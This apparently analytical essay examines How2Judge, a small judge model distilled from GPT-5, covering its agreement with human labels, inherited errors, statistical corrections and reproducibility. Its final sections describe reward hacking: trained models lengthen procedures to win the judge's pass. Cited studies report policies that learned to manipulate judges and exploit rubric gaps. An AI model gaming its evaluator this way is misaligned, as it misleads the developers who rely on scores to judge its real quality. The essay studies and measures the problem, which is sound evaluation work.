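A small judge may also depend heavily on the prompt it was trained with. When Hu and colleagues ran two older fine-tuned judges with the Themis prompts, AutoJ-13B gave no valid results and CritiqueLLM-6B completed only about 70% of the items. To make Themis more flexible, they reworded its criteria, left some out at random and varied the rating scale during training. Average error also fell slightly on both test sets, from 0.699 to 0.684 and from 0.703 to 0.676.

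Chang and colleagues describe only one judge prompt for How2Score, so How2Judge may not follow a new version of the prompt's rule about vagueness. With GPT-5, a researcher could change the rule and rescore the whole benchmark for $15. To be sure that How2Judge applies the change, they may need to train it again on new labels, which will soon have to come from a different teacher model.

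## What the small judge keeps and what it loses

Chang and colleagues tested How2Judge on the same 200 human-labelled procedures as GPT-5. How2Judge agreed with the human majority on 80.5% of them, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5. How2Judge seems to have lost 2.5 percentage points in distillation, but a gap that small could be chance. The two models agreed with each other on 90.5% of the procedures.

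### Agreement with people

The percentages correspond to 161, 181 and 166 procedures. Each verdict is either a pass or a fail, so when the two judges differ, exactly one matches the human majority. They differ on 19 procedures, and GPT-5 matches the majority on five more procedures overall than How2Judge does, so GPT-5 must match it on 12 of the 19 and How2Judge on the other 7.

| | How2Judge matches the majority | How2Judge does not | Total |
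|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 matches the majority | 154 | 12 | 166 |
| GPT-5 does not | 7 | 27 | 34 |
| Total | 161 | 39 | 200 |

A sign test looks only at the 19 disagreements. If the judges were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would be

p = 2 × [C(19,12) + C(19,13) + … + C(19,19)] / 2¹⁹ ≈ 0.36

where C(19,k) is the number of ways to choose k procedures out of 19. Equally accurate judges would produce such a split about 36% of the time, so there is no good evidence that distillation made the judge less accurate.

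There is no good evidence that How2Judge kept GPT-5's accuracy, either. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about −2 to 7 points, so How2Judge could be slightly better than GPT-5 or clearly worse. Researchers would need about 1,200 procedures to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 2.5 points. They would have to pay annotators only for the 114 or so on which the judges disagree, about $2,000 at $18 each. But GPT-5 would have to judge all 1,200 before OpenAI removes it on 11 December.

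How2Judge agreed with people on 79.6% of the procedures that the majority failed and 81.4% of those it passed. These figures give the student's own table, again by inference:

| | Human majority: fail | Human majority: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| How2Judge: fail | 78 | 19 | 97 |
| How2Judge: pass | 20 | 83 | 103 |
| Total | 98 | 102 | 200 |

How2Judge has a Cohen's kappa of about 0.61, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5. It missed four more failures than GPT-5 did and wrongly failed one more procedure. Like its teacher, it makes the two kinds of error about equally often on this set.

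Kappa between the student and its teacher, GPT-5, is higher, at 0.81. Even a perfect copy would not reach 1, because GPT-5 sometimes changes its own verdict. If 5% of GPT-5's verdicts flip between runs, a student that always gave GPT-5's more common verdict would still differ from a single run on 5 to 10 of the 200 procedures. A good part of the 19 disagreements could therefore come from GPT-5's randomness.

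Small models generally know fewer facts than large ones. That may matter little when the reference settles the question, as it does for the missing wait in the apartment sale. It could matter more for specialist procedures, which the 200 procedures do not include. For example, if a generated laboratory method uses a different temperature from the reference, the judge has to know whether the reaction would still work.

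### Pass rates under three judges

Two judges can agree on most procedures and still give noticeably different pass rates. Chang and colleagues had three judges score procedures from the same three models. The scores below are from before the models' training with How2Score as a reward.

| Writer | How2Judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 38.5 | 32.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 30.3 | 27.1 | 15.7 |
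| Olmo 3 7B Think | 27.3 | 20.6 | 13.5 |

All three judges put the models in the same order, but How2Judge passed about twice as many procedures as Gemini did. These percentages depend on how strict the judge is, so none of them can be read as the share of procedures that would work. Without human labels for these models' procedures, we can't tell which judge is closest to the right level of strictness.

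How2Judge's scores are also 3.2, 5.9 and 6.7 points above GPT-5's, although on the 200 labelled procedures it passed only three more than GPT-5 did. Much of this can be explained by the low pass rates. Let q be the share of procedures that GPT-5 passes, a the share of GPT-5's failures that How2Judge passes, and b the share of GPT-5's passes that How2Judge fails. How2Judge's score is then

s = q × (1 − b) + (1 − q) × a

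On the labelled set, GPT-5 passed 100 procedures and failed 100. How2Judge disagreed with it on 19 and passed three more overall, so it must have passed 11 of GPT-5's failures and failed 8 of its passes. Therefore, a is 11% and b is 8%. When half of the procedures pass, these errors nearly cancel. But GPT-5 passes only 20.6% of the Olmo model's procedures, which leaves How2Judge far more failures to pass by mistake. The formula predicts a How2Judge score of 27.7 for that model, and the actual score was 27.3.

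The formula predicts scores of 37.4 and 33.0 for the Qwen models, whose actual scores are 38.5 and 30.3. How2Judge can therefore score weak models higher than GPT-5 does without being especially lenient. With the same error rates, it would score a model lower than GPT-5 does if GPT-5 scored that model above about 58%.

However, How2Judge's error rates cannot be the same for every model it judges. It passed only 0.06% of the procedures from an early checkpoint of Olmo 2 1B, so it must detect nearly all of that model's failures. It probably makes most of its mistakes on procedures that are fluent but flawed, and some models produce more of those than others.

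As a result, the gaps between models change with the judge. Qwen 3 4B leads the Olmo model by 6.5 points under GPT-5 but by only 3.0 under How2Judge. The gap between the two Qwen models is larger under How2Judge, at 8.2 points compared with 5.5 under GPT-5.

A leaderboard should therefore not mix scores from the two judges. If GPT-5 scored Qwen 3 4B and How2Judge scored the Olmo model, the Olmo model would lead 27.3 to 27.1, although both judges rank it below Qwen. Subtracting the average gap of 5.2 points from How2Judge's scores would bring them within about 2 points of GPT-5's for these three models, which is still too rough to compare models with similar scores.

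### Errors copied from the teacher

Fine-tuning makes the student more likely to give GPT-5's responses, whether or not they are correct. The effect of a wrong label depends on whether the mistake is random or systematic. If GPT-5 occasionally fails a good recipe by chance, it will still pass many similar recipes, and the student learns mostly from those. But if GPT-5 fails every recipe with a shorter lentil soak than the reference, the student learns that a shorter soak is a critical failure, just as it learns that a missing cooking time is one.

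In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a small model to choose among options, such as which department should handle a message, and deliberately corrupted some of its 2,818 training labels. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while replacing 20% with the option most easily confused with the correct one lowered it by 7.4 points.

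Each result comes from a single run. Khan and Misri also used the test items to choose the confusable options, which may have exaggerated the damage. Still, it makes sense that consistent errors did more damage than random ones, because they form a pattern the model can learn, while random errors conflict with one another.

How2Judge repeats 27 of GPT-5's 34 disagreements with the human majority. If the two judges' errors were independent, they would share about seven (34 × 39 / 200). The correlation between their errors is about 0.68. By comparison, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs in a group of ten judges.

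Correlated judges add less information than their number suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent judges. For the ten judges, this gives the 3.5 that Hossain and colleagues report. For GPT-5 and How2Judge together, it gives 1.2. A researcher who uses How2Judge to confirm a GPT-5 verdict therefore gains little. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) similarly warns that agreement between related models may reflect what one inherited from the other.

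Distillation may not explain all 27 shared errors. Some procedures are hard for any judge, and on others the human majority may be wrong and both models right. An unrelated judge would help separate these explanations. For example, if Gemini 2.5 Pro made 20 of the same 34 errors, most of the overlap would probably come from the procedures or the human labels rather than from distillation.

Agreement with the teacher cannot reveal inherited errors, because a student that copies every mistake agrees perfectly. It also doesn't determine the student's accuracy. GPT-5 matches people on 83.0% of procedures, and How2Judge matches GPT-5 on 90.5%. From these figures alone, How2Judge could match people on anywhere from 73.5% of procedures, if it is wrong whenever the two models differ, to 92.5%, if it is always right when they differ. Human labels are needed to find where it falls in that range.

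Testing a student on its teacher's labels can make it look better than a student trained on human labels. *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026) describes this problem in small models that predict where a person is looking. Two students had average errors of 0.174 and 0.172 on their own teachers' labels, compared with 0.210 for a student trained on human annotation, but they were only reproducing the labels they had learned from. The paper concludes that even a small human-annotated sample is a better test.

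The classifier in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) was distilled from Llama Guard 3, the best of several candidate teachers. The teacher's macro-F1 was only 0.517 out of 1, so a student could match it closely and still classify poorly. For this reason, the researchers did not use the teacher to label the test set.

Agreement with many other models isn't a safe substitute for human labels either. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 judges on material in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with one another. Most of that gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. Whether a flaw in a recipe is critical falls somewhere between subjective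 and verifiable, so the size of the gap for How2Score is hard to predict.

A small model may inherit more from its teacher than the task it was trained on. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three small models on a teacher's answers to ordinary task questions, none of which asked for opinions about demographic groups. In every combination tested, the students' preferences about such groups still moved towards the teacher's. How2Judge could have picked up preferences from GPT-5 in the same way, such as a liking for a certain writing style, even if no training example mentions style.

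If an independent source can identify the teacher's mistakes, researchers can remove them before training. *CHSM8* (2026) distilled a 31-billion-parameter model into a 1-billion-parameter model to describe how people play chess. The student matched its teacher more closely than a second run of the teacher did, but 4.5% of its labels contradicted the data about the game, close to the teacher's 4.7%. After the researchers trained it without the contradicted labels, the rate fell to 0.5%.

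No such data exists for most how-to instructions. But people could examine a sample of GPT-5's verdicts, find a recurring mistake such as the soaking rule, and remove or correct the labels that show it. They would then have to retrain How2Judge.

### When a student is closer to people than its teacher

A small model can agree with people at least as well as the larger teacher model it was trained to copy. In *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) had Mistral Large 3 (675 billion parameters) rate how private the content of 200,000 texts was, from 1 to 5, then trained several small models on the ratings. The best (about 150 million parameters) gave the same rating as the teacher on only 74.9% of new texts. But on 250 texts that people had rated, its Krippendorff's alpha with the average human rating was 0.737,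 compared with 0.716 for the teacher.

The researchers caution that this does not make the student "more correct". They suggest that training on so many examples smoothed out the teacher's random variation, but they did not test this. Like averaging repeated runs, such smoothing would remove random mistakes but leave systematic ones.

The difference of 0.021 in alpha may also be due to chance, since there were only 250 texts and the researchers give no confidence interval for it. Agreement with individual people was much lower for both models, at 0.514 for the student and 0.502 for the teacher. Agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.54. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that comparing a judge with an average of human ratings makes the judge look better than it is.

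The student clearly learned from distillation, since Mistral 7B, a general model about 50 times its size, had an alpha of only 0.563 without this training. The result shows that, on at least one task, distillation can produce a judge with a small fraction of the original's parameters that still agrees with people as well as the original does.

However, privacy ratings may be an unusually favourable case. Names, illnesses and confessions are visible in the text, so a small model can learn to recognise them. To find a missing step in a procedure, the judge has to compare two lists. How2Judge may also have had less random variation to smooth out, because Chang and colleagues had already discarded procedures on which GPT-5 gave two different verdicts.

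### Other tasks and newer models

How2Judge's agreement figures apply to one protocol, with a goal, a reference and a pass-or-fail verdict. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, March 2026) tested whether specialised judges work on other tasks. The study has 534 examples in eight categories, including harmful behaviour, damage to a brand's reputation and factual accuracy, and compares five specialised models with Qwen2.5 7B, a general model with no special training as a judge.

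All five specialists did worse than the general model on average, and the two versions of ShieldGemma, a safety filter, did about as well as random guessing. The best specialist, Granite 3 Guardian, beat Qwen2.5 7B in four of the six categories within its intended use. The results for each category are rough, because one person labelled all the examples and some categories have only a few dozen. It is still fairly clear overall that the specialists were useful mainly for the tasks they were trained on.

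Four of the five are safety filters, which were never meant to follow new criteria. Prometheus 2 is a closer comparison for How2Judge, because it is a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to judge answers by criteria the user supplies. It gave unexpected results with Biskupski and Kleber's own prompts. With its developers' prompt, it beat the general model only at spotting personal information. Biskupski and Kleber suspect that it struggled because it had not trained on two-way verdicts or because it needed reference answers. How2Judge might likewise struggle if it were asked for a score from 1 to 5 or had no reference procedure.

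If How2Judge misjudges a new type of procedure, a longer prompt is unlikely to fix the problem, and more training examples are a better remedy. Detailed criteria and requests to reason step by step mainly helped models with at least 32 billion parameters, along with Qwen2.5 14B. Most smaller models gained little, and some did better with a basic prompt. Asking a model to review its own first verdict usually made the results worse, especially for two of the smaller models.

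Small judges may also explain their verdicts less well. Biskupski and Kleber rated up to 98% of the explanations from GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter model as high quality, compared with 80% to 86% for Qwen2.5 7B, whose explanations sometimes did not fit its verdicts. Training on GPT-5's responses may have improved How2Judge's explanations, but its 80.5% agreement covers only the verdicts. Anyone using its list of failures to repair a recipe should check a sample of the explanations first.

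A judge can also become outdated when the models it judges improve, even if its task stays the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of mathematics problems, and tested them on answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. On these problems, every judge was less accurate on the stronger models' answers.

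Mistakes by strong models may be harder to spot, but the judges' training data also mattered. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers were more accurate on those answers than judges trained on the weaker models' answers. They also did fairly well on the weaker models' answers, whereas judges trained on the weaker models' answers had more difficulty with the stronger models' answers. All the judges lost some accuracy on questions they had not seen in training.

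How2Judge learned from a mixture of weak and strong writers, which should help. But models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote procedures for StepBench, are newer than all 14 of those writers. If the newer models' remaining mistakes are subtler, How2Judge may miss more of them and overstate the models' progress. Singh and colleagues found that continuing to train a judge on newer answers gave balanced results across old and new models. For How2Judge, however, the labels for newer answers would soon have to come from a teacher other than GPT-5.

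### What fixed weights make reproducible

Anyone who saves a copy of How2Judge can use the same weights that scored Olmo 2 in 2026 to score a model released in 2028, or rescore old procedures to check a published result. Other groups can test the judge for weaknesses.

A model with fixed weights can still give different verdicts on the same input, because a change of GPU, batch size, software version or number format can cause rounding differences that change a close verdict. Biskupski and Kleber had 12 models judge all their examples five times at temperature 0, with three prompts each. The lowest agreement between runs for any model and prompt was 95.54%, and some of the smaller models were more consistent than GPT-4o. They did not vary the hardware or software separately, so the study does not show how much each contributes.

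These flips should have little effect on a full benchmark score. If 1% of How2Judge's verdicts on 7,000 procedures flipped independently between two computers, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.12 points. A change that made the judge stricter throughout would matter much more, and compressing the model could cause one. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and users often compress them to 4 bits to save memory. Because this changes the weights, the compressed model is effectively a new judge and needs its own comparison with human labels.

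The way a program reads the judge's replies can also affect the score. On the most complicated examples in Biskupski and Kleber's study, several models with up to 32 billion parameters gave a correctly formatted answer only 74% to 85% of the time when asked to reason step by step. If 2% of How2Judge's replies were unreadable and a program counted them as failures, a score of 50% would fall to 49%. That drop is about eight times the standard deviation caused by the random flips.

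Chang and colleagues' results show why records are necessary. The paper lists scores for the same Olmo checkpoints in two places, and the scores differ. The last pretraining checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B has 21.59 in one list and 17.19 in the other, a far larger gap than random variation would produce on 7,000 procedures. For four of the five finished instruction-following models, the two scores are within 0.7 points of each other. The researchers may have prompted the unfinished models differently, but the paper does not explain the difference, and having the judge's weights is not enough to resolve the question.

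To make a How2Judge score repeatable, researchers should record:

- a hash of the weight files and of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because the files under a model's name can change
- the full judge prompt, including the markers that the software adds around it
- the number format and any compression of the weights
- the temperature, seed, length limit and any reasoning setting
- the serving program, its version and whether its repeatable mode was on, along with the versions of the GPU software
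- the type and number of GPUs and the batch size
- the program that extracts the verdict, and what it does with unreadable replies
- every goal, reference, generated procedure and full judge response

The generated procedures are especially important to store when a hosted model wrote them. Chang and colleagues ran the hosted reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, so even the same version would write different steps if run again. Once OpenAI removes GPT-5, most researchers will be unable to regenerate its How2Bench procedures, but anyone with the stored text can still score it with How2Judge.

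## Using the small judge for benchmark scores and training rewards

How2Everything uses How2Judge to score models on How2Bench and to supply rewards for training models to write better procedures. The judge's errors matter more in training, because a model can learn to write the kind of procedure that the judge wrongly passes.

### Scores from 1 to 32 billion parameters

Chang and colleagues used How2Judge to score 50 Olmo checkpoints, ten from each of five training runs. The table shows four points in each run. Post-training is the last stage, in which a model learns to follow instructions.

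| Training run | First checkpoint | End of pretraining | After midtraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B | 0.06 | 1.59 | 6.39 | 5.96 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.09 | 10.43 | 22.29 | 27.36 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 1.79 | 17.74 | 35.50 | 40.56 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.13 | 21.59 | 24.91 | 30.23 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 6.21 | 31.00 | 38.31 | 43.16 |

Within each generation of Olmo, the larger model scores higher at every stage shown. Scores also rise fairly steadily during training, which makes How2Bench useful to model developers, since many difficult benchmarks give small models scores close to zero. However, How2Bench is not very informative for the weakest models either. The researchers say the 1-billion-parameter model reaches non-trivial performance about 5% of the way through pretraining, but its score there was 0.56%, or 39 procedures out of 7,000.

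Better formatting does not explain most of the improvement. In one set of results for Olmo 3 32B, the share of procedures with the wrong number of steps fell from 9.4% to 2.4% early in pretraining and stayed at or below that level. Over the rest of pretraining, the score rose from 13.3 to 32.3.

Longer answers explain only part of the increase in Olmo 2 32B's score during midtraining. Its average procedure grew from 76 to 95 tokens. The association between length and passing would predict a rise in score from 17.7 to about 22.5, but the score reached 35.5.

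### Correcting a pass rate for judge error

A judge can put models in the right order and still give the wrong pass rates. Suppose that people would pass a share θ of a model's procedures. If the judge passes a share s of the good procedures and a share f of the bad ones, its pass rate p is

p = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f

Solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. On the 200 human-labelled procedures, How2Judge passed 81.4% of the good ones and 20.4% of the bad ones. For Qwen 3 8B, which scored 38.5 before reinforcement learning and 48.6 after it, the corrected scores are

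(0.385 − 0.204) / (0.814 − 0.204) = 29.7%

(0.486 − 0.204) / (0.814 − 0.204) = 46.3%

With these error rates, raw scores below about 52% are too high and those above it are too low. The correction also increases the gain from 10.1 to 16.6 points, because it divides every difference between scores by 0.61.

The corrected scores are much less certain than the raw ones. Lee and colleagues' formula gives 95% confidence intervals of about 18% to 39% for the first score and 37% to 56% for the second. For the first, about 97% of the variance comes from having only 200 human labels to estimate the error rates, so judging more procedures would hardly narrow the interval. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 900 labelled procedures, or $16,000 at the price Chang and colleagues paid. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough, but the corrected score there is zero,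 and they cut off the half of the interval that falls below zero.

### Where the correction fails

For the first checkpoint of Olmo 2 1B, which scored 0.06%, the corrected score is

(0.0006 − 0.204) / (0.814 − 0.204) = −33%

A negative pass rate is impossible. How2Judge catches nearly all of this model's failures, so the 20.4% error rate from the labelled set does not apply to this model. The correction gives a negative result for the 33 of 50 checkpoints that score below 20.4.

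A positive result can be just as wrong, though less obviously so. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, made Gemma appear 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49.

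The judge was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma (s − f = 0.09) than for Qwen (s − f = 0.38). The correction divides by s − f, so a small value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

Fiedler therefore recommends human labels for each model, and got the best results with a method called prediction-powered inference:

θ = H + λ × (P − P_H)

Here H is the share of a labelled sample that people pass, P_H is the share of that sample that the judge passes, and P is the judge's pass rate on the full test set. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge follows the human labels. Suppose people pass 30% of a sample of 200 procedures by one model, while How2Judge passes 42% of that sample and 38.5% of the full set of 7,000. The judge's higher pass rate on the sample suggests that the sample was a little easier than the full set, so with a λ of 0.54 the estimate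 falls from 30% to about 28%.

The human labels determine the overall score and the judge only adjusts for chance variation in the sample, so a poor judge does limited harm. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this method more precise than the older correction. In the biology comparison, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

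On How2Bench, given How2Judge's error rates and a true pass rate of about 30%, 200 human labels combined with the judge's 7,000 verdicts would be only about as informative as 300 human labels alone. The human labels cost $3,600 per model, which is reasonable when the actual pass rate matters but would be excessive for tracking dozens of checkpoints, where the raw scores are adequate.

Both methods also treat the human labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the annotators' mistakes carry over into the judge's estimated error rates.

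### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more probable. Imitating reference procedures had not worked well for models that already followed instructions. It lowered Olmo 3 7B's score from 30.2 to 22.1, but it also made the answers about a quarter shorter, which alone would be expected to lower the score by about as much. Unlike imitation, which teaches one author's version of a procedure, training with How2Score can reward any version that passes.

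Chang and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B, Qwen 3 8B and Olmo 3 7B Think for 1,000 steps, using 100,000 procedures with little similarity to those in How2Bench. Each model wrote eight procedures per goal, with four goals in a batch. If each step used one batch, How2Judge produced 32,000 verdicts per run. The same number of verdicts from GPT-5 would have cost only about $70, but a provider cannot change a locally stored judge halfway through training.

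The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the eight attempts at the same goal. An attempt with reward r receives an advantage of

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If three of the eight procedures pass and nothing else differs, each pass has an advantage of 1.29 and each failure has one of −0.77. If only one passes, its advantage is 2.65, so a mistaken pass on a difficult goal can have a large effect. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that goal.

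The total reward is the sum of three parts:

- 1 if How2Judge finds no critical failure, and 0 otherwise
- 1 if the answer is a correctly numbered list with the required number of steps, and 0 otherwise
- a length reward between 0 and 1

The length reward depends on the ratio r of the answer's tokens to the reference's:

L(r) = 1, if r is between 0.8 and 1.2

L(r) = exp[−5 × (|r − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8], otherwise

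An answer 1.34 times as long as the reference gets 0.42, and one 1.53 times as long gets 0.13. Lengthening an answer from 1.2 to 1.53 times the reference therefore loses 0.87, nearly as much as a pass is worth. The extra length is worthwhile only if it makes a pass far more likely.

### Training without the length reward

In preliminary runs, the researchers trained the two Qwen models without the length reward.

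| Model | Score with length reward | Length relative to reference | Score without length reward | Length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 43.5 | 1.01 | 54.4 | 1.34 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 48.6 | 1.00 | 67.0 | 1.53 |

Both models learned to write longer procedures, and their scores rose sharply. The association between length and passing in ordinary answers predicts almost exactly this increase. Applying that association to the scores with the length reward gives 55.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 67.6 for the larger one.

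The model probably raised its score mostly by exploiting the judge, though some of the extra words, such as cooking times and temperatures, could have been useful. The score of 67.0 would put an 8-billion-parameter model above Claude Opus 4.5, at 64.3, and almost level with GPT-5, at 68.0. 1,000 steps of training are unlikely to have closed that gap in practical knowledge. Wordier rewrites had also raised scores in the researchers' earlier experiments.

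Published scores from other judges for these long answers would make the evidence stronger. Human readers could also check whether the additional text contains details someone would need.

With the length reward, the final answers averaged 0.94 to 1.01 times the length of the references, so the models did not use the 20% of extra length that carries no penalty. Length is also unlikely to explain the remaining gain for Qwen 3 8B, whose answers averaged 97 tokens after training, compared with 99 for the untrained model in a test without reasoning. However, the length reward stops only the one kind of exploitation that its designers had noticed.

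### Scores from outside judges

To check whether the models had learned habits that only How2Judge rewards, Chang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same procedures. The table covers the runs with the length reward.

| Model | How2Judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 30.3 to 43.5 (+13.2) | 27.1 to 36.3 (+9.2) | 15.7 to 24.8 (+9.2) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 38.5 to 48.6 (+10.1) | 32.6 to 41.4 (+8.8) | 20.1 to 28.1 (+8.0) |
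| Olmo 3 7B Think | 27.3 to 37.9 (+10.6) | 20.6 to 31.7 (+11.1) | 13.5 to 20.3 (+6.8) |

All three models improved under all three judges. The average gain was 11.3 points under How2Judge, 9.7 under GPT-5 and 8.0 under Gemini. Gemini is much stricter and passed few procedures to begin with, so the smaller gain under Gemini does not necessarily mean that part of the improvement was fake. For every model, the odds of passing rose at least as much under Gemini (by factors of 1.78, 1.56 and 1.63) as under How2Judge (1.77, 1.51 and 1.62).

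Gemini's verdicts are the better evidence because How2Judge learned from GPT-5 and shares many of its mistakes. But all three judges used the same references and rubric, so a model that learns to satisfy a mistaken rule will score higher with all three.

The gains also extended to subjects outside the training data. When the researchers trained Qwen 3 8B only on science procedures, its overall score rose by 9.4 points, nearly as much as with all 14 topics. Its score rose by 7.5 points for food and 10.8 for sport, though science procedures contain little about either. The model must have learned something general. This could be to include every necessary action and quantity, or it could equally be a style that judges prefer, and we can't tell which from the scores.

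Results for Olmo 3 7B checkpoints are similarly ambiguous. After the same preparatory fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised the score of a checkpoint from 10% of the way through pretraining by 3.6 points and that of the final checkpoint by 20.3. Chang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the training draws on real ability and not just formatting, but a more capable model may also be better at discovering what a judge scores highly.

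The training did not broadly harm the models' other abilities. Across 12 other benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the average score of each of the three models rose by between 0.1 and 1.1 points.

### Why a good judge can be a poor reward

How2Judge agreed with people on 80.5% of 200 procedures, but none of those came from a model trained to satisfy it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple formula:

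judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random, so it favours no particular way of writing and mostly averages out over thousands of attempts. Bias favours the same features every time, so a model can earn more reward by producing more of them. In the paper, reward hacking means that training increases the bias term while true quality stays the same or falls.

Random errors in training rewards do surprisingly little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak score of 0.892 on tests of computer code when 5% of good answers were randomly failed and 5% of bad ones randomly passed during training. The peak was 0.899 with error rates of 15%, 0.869 with 30%, and 0.781 with 50%, when the verdicts contain no information. Each result comes from one or two runs, but How2Judge's error rates of about 20% would probably be harmless if its errors were random. Its preference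 for longer answers shows that some of them are not random.

The usual accuracy tests cannot show how much a model will exploit such errors. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that language models used to check mathematics answers were more accurate than fixed rules in ordinary tests but easier to exploit in training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against several judges to see which weaknesses it would exploit. They compared two judges, one 97.9% accurate and the other 93.3%. On difficult problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

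Lyu and colleagues explain this with a quantity called exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share with the flaw × share of those that the judge passes

A model can learn a trick only if it first produces the trick by chance and the judge rewards it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the weakness with the highest exposure at the start. The researchers had taught the model some flawed answers beforehand because such answers were otherwise too rare, so the experiment does not show how often exploitation arises naturally.

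Length was easy to exploit in How2Everything partly because the opportunity arose so often. Almost any procedure can be a little longer, and the judge often rewards the added length. Training can also find errors too rare to appear in a set of 200 labels. If one answer in 5,000 contains a phrase that reliably misleads How2Judge, the labelled set will probably contain no example. A training run with 32,000 attempts would produce about six, and each time the phrase was rewarded, the model would become more likely to use it again.

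Outside judges can miss the problem too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) distilled small judges from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and used them as rewards. With judges that gave only a score, the trained models eventually earned nearly the maximum reward while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. With judges that reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b's ratings rose as well, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that one of the trained models had learned to manipulate judges instead of doing what users asked. GPT-4.1 also preferred this model's answers to those of a stronger model about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing test.

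Agreement with the large judge, measured beforehand, did not predict the fall in ratings. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the large judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.878 compared with 0.859), but only the 14-billion-parameter judge led to falling ratings.

The published How2Everything results don't suggest manipulation this blatant. The required list format and the length reward make it difficult, and the scores after training are far from the maximum. But the training was also much lighter. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the large judge's ratings began to climb rapidly only after 700 to 1,000 steps of at least 1,000 answers each, whereas a How2Everything batch had 32 answers. A longer run could expose weaknesses that this one did not.

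A judge can also apply its rubric correctly and still reward the wrong thing if the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked trained models with three judges from different companies. A stronger training judge reduced exploitation, but judges with the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes a weak judge of medical answers that became less reliable during training, as the share of newly credited rubric items that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

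Chang and colleagues could run a similar check by having a judge choose which of two procedures is better to follow, without the How2Score rubric or the reference. Human labels would be more convincing, but no annotators labelled the trained models' procedures. If How2Judge passes 35% of Qwen 3 8B's bad procedures after training, up from 20% before, the model's entire 10.1-point gain could be judge error. The results from GPT-5 and Gemini make that unlikely, but they cannot rule out a smaller increase in the share of bad procedures that pass.

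Having people label about 350 procedures from before training and 350 from after it would cost $12,600 and give an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 40%. The annotators should see the procedures in random order, without knowing which came from the trained model. The same labels would also show whether How2Judge's error rates had changed.
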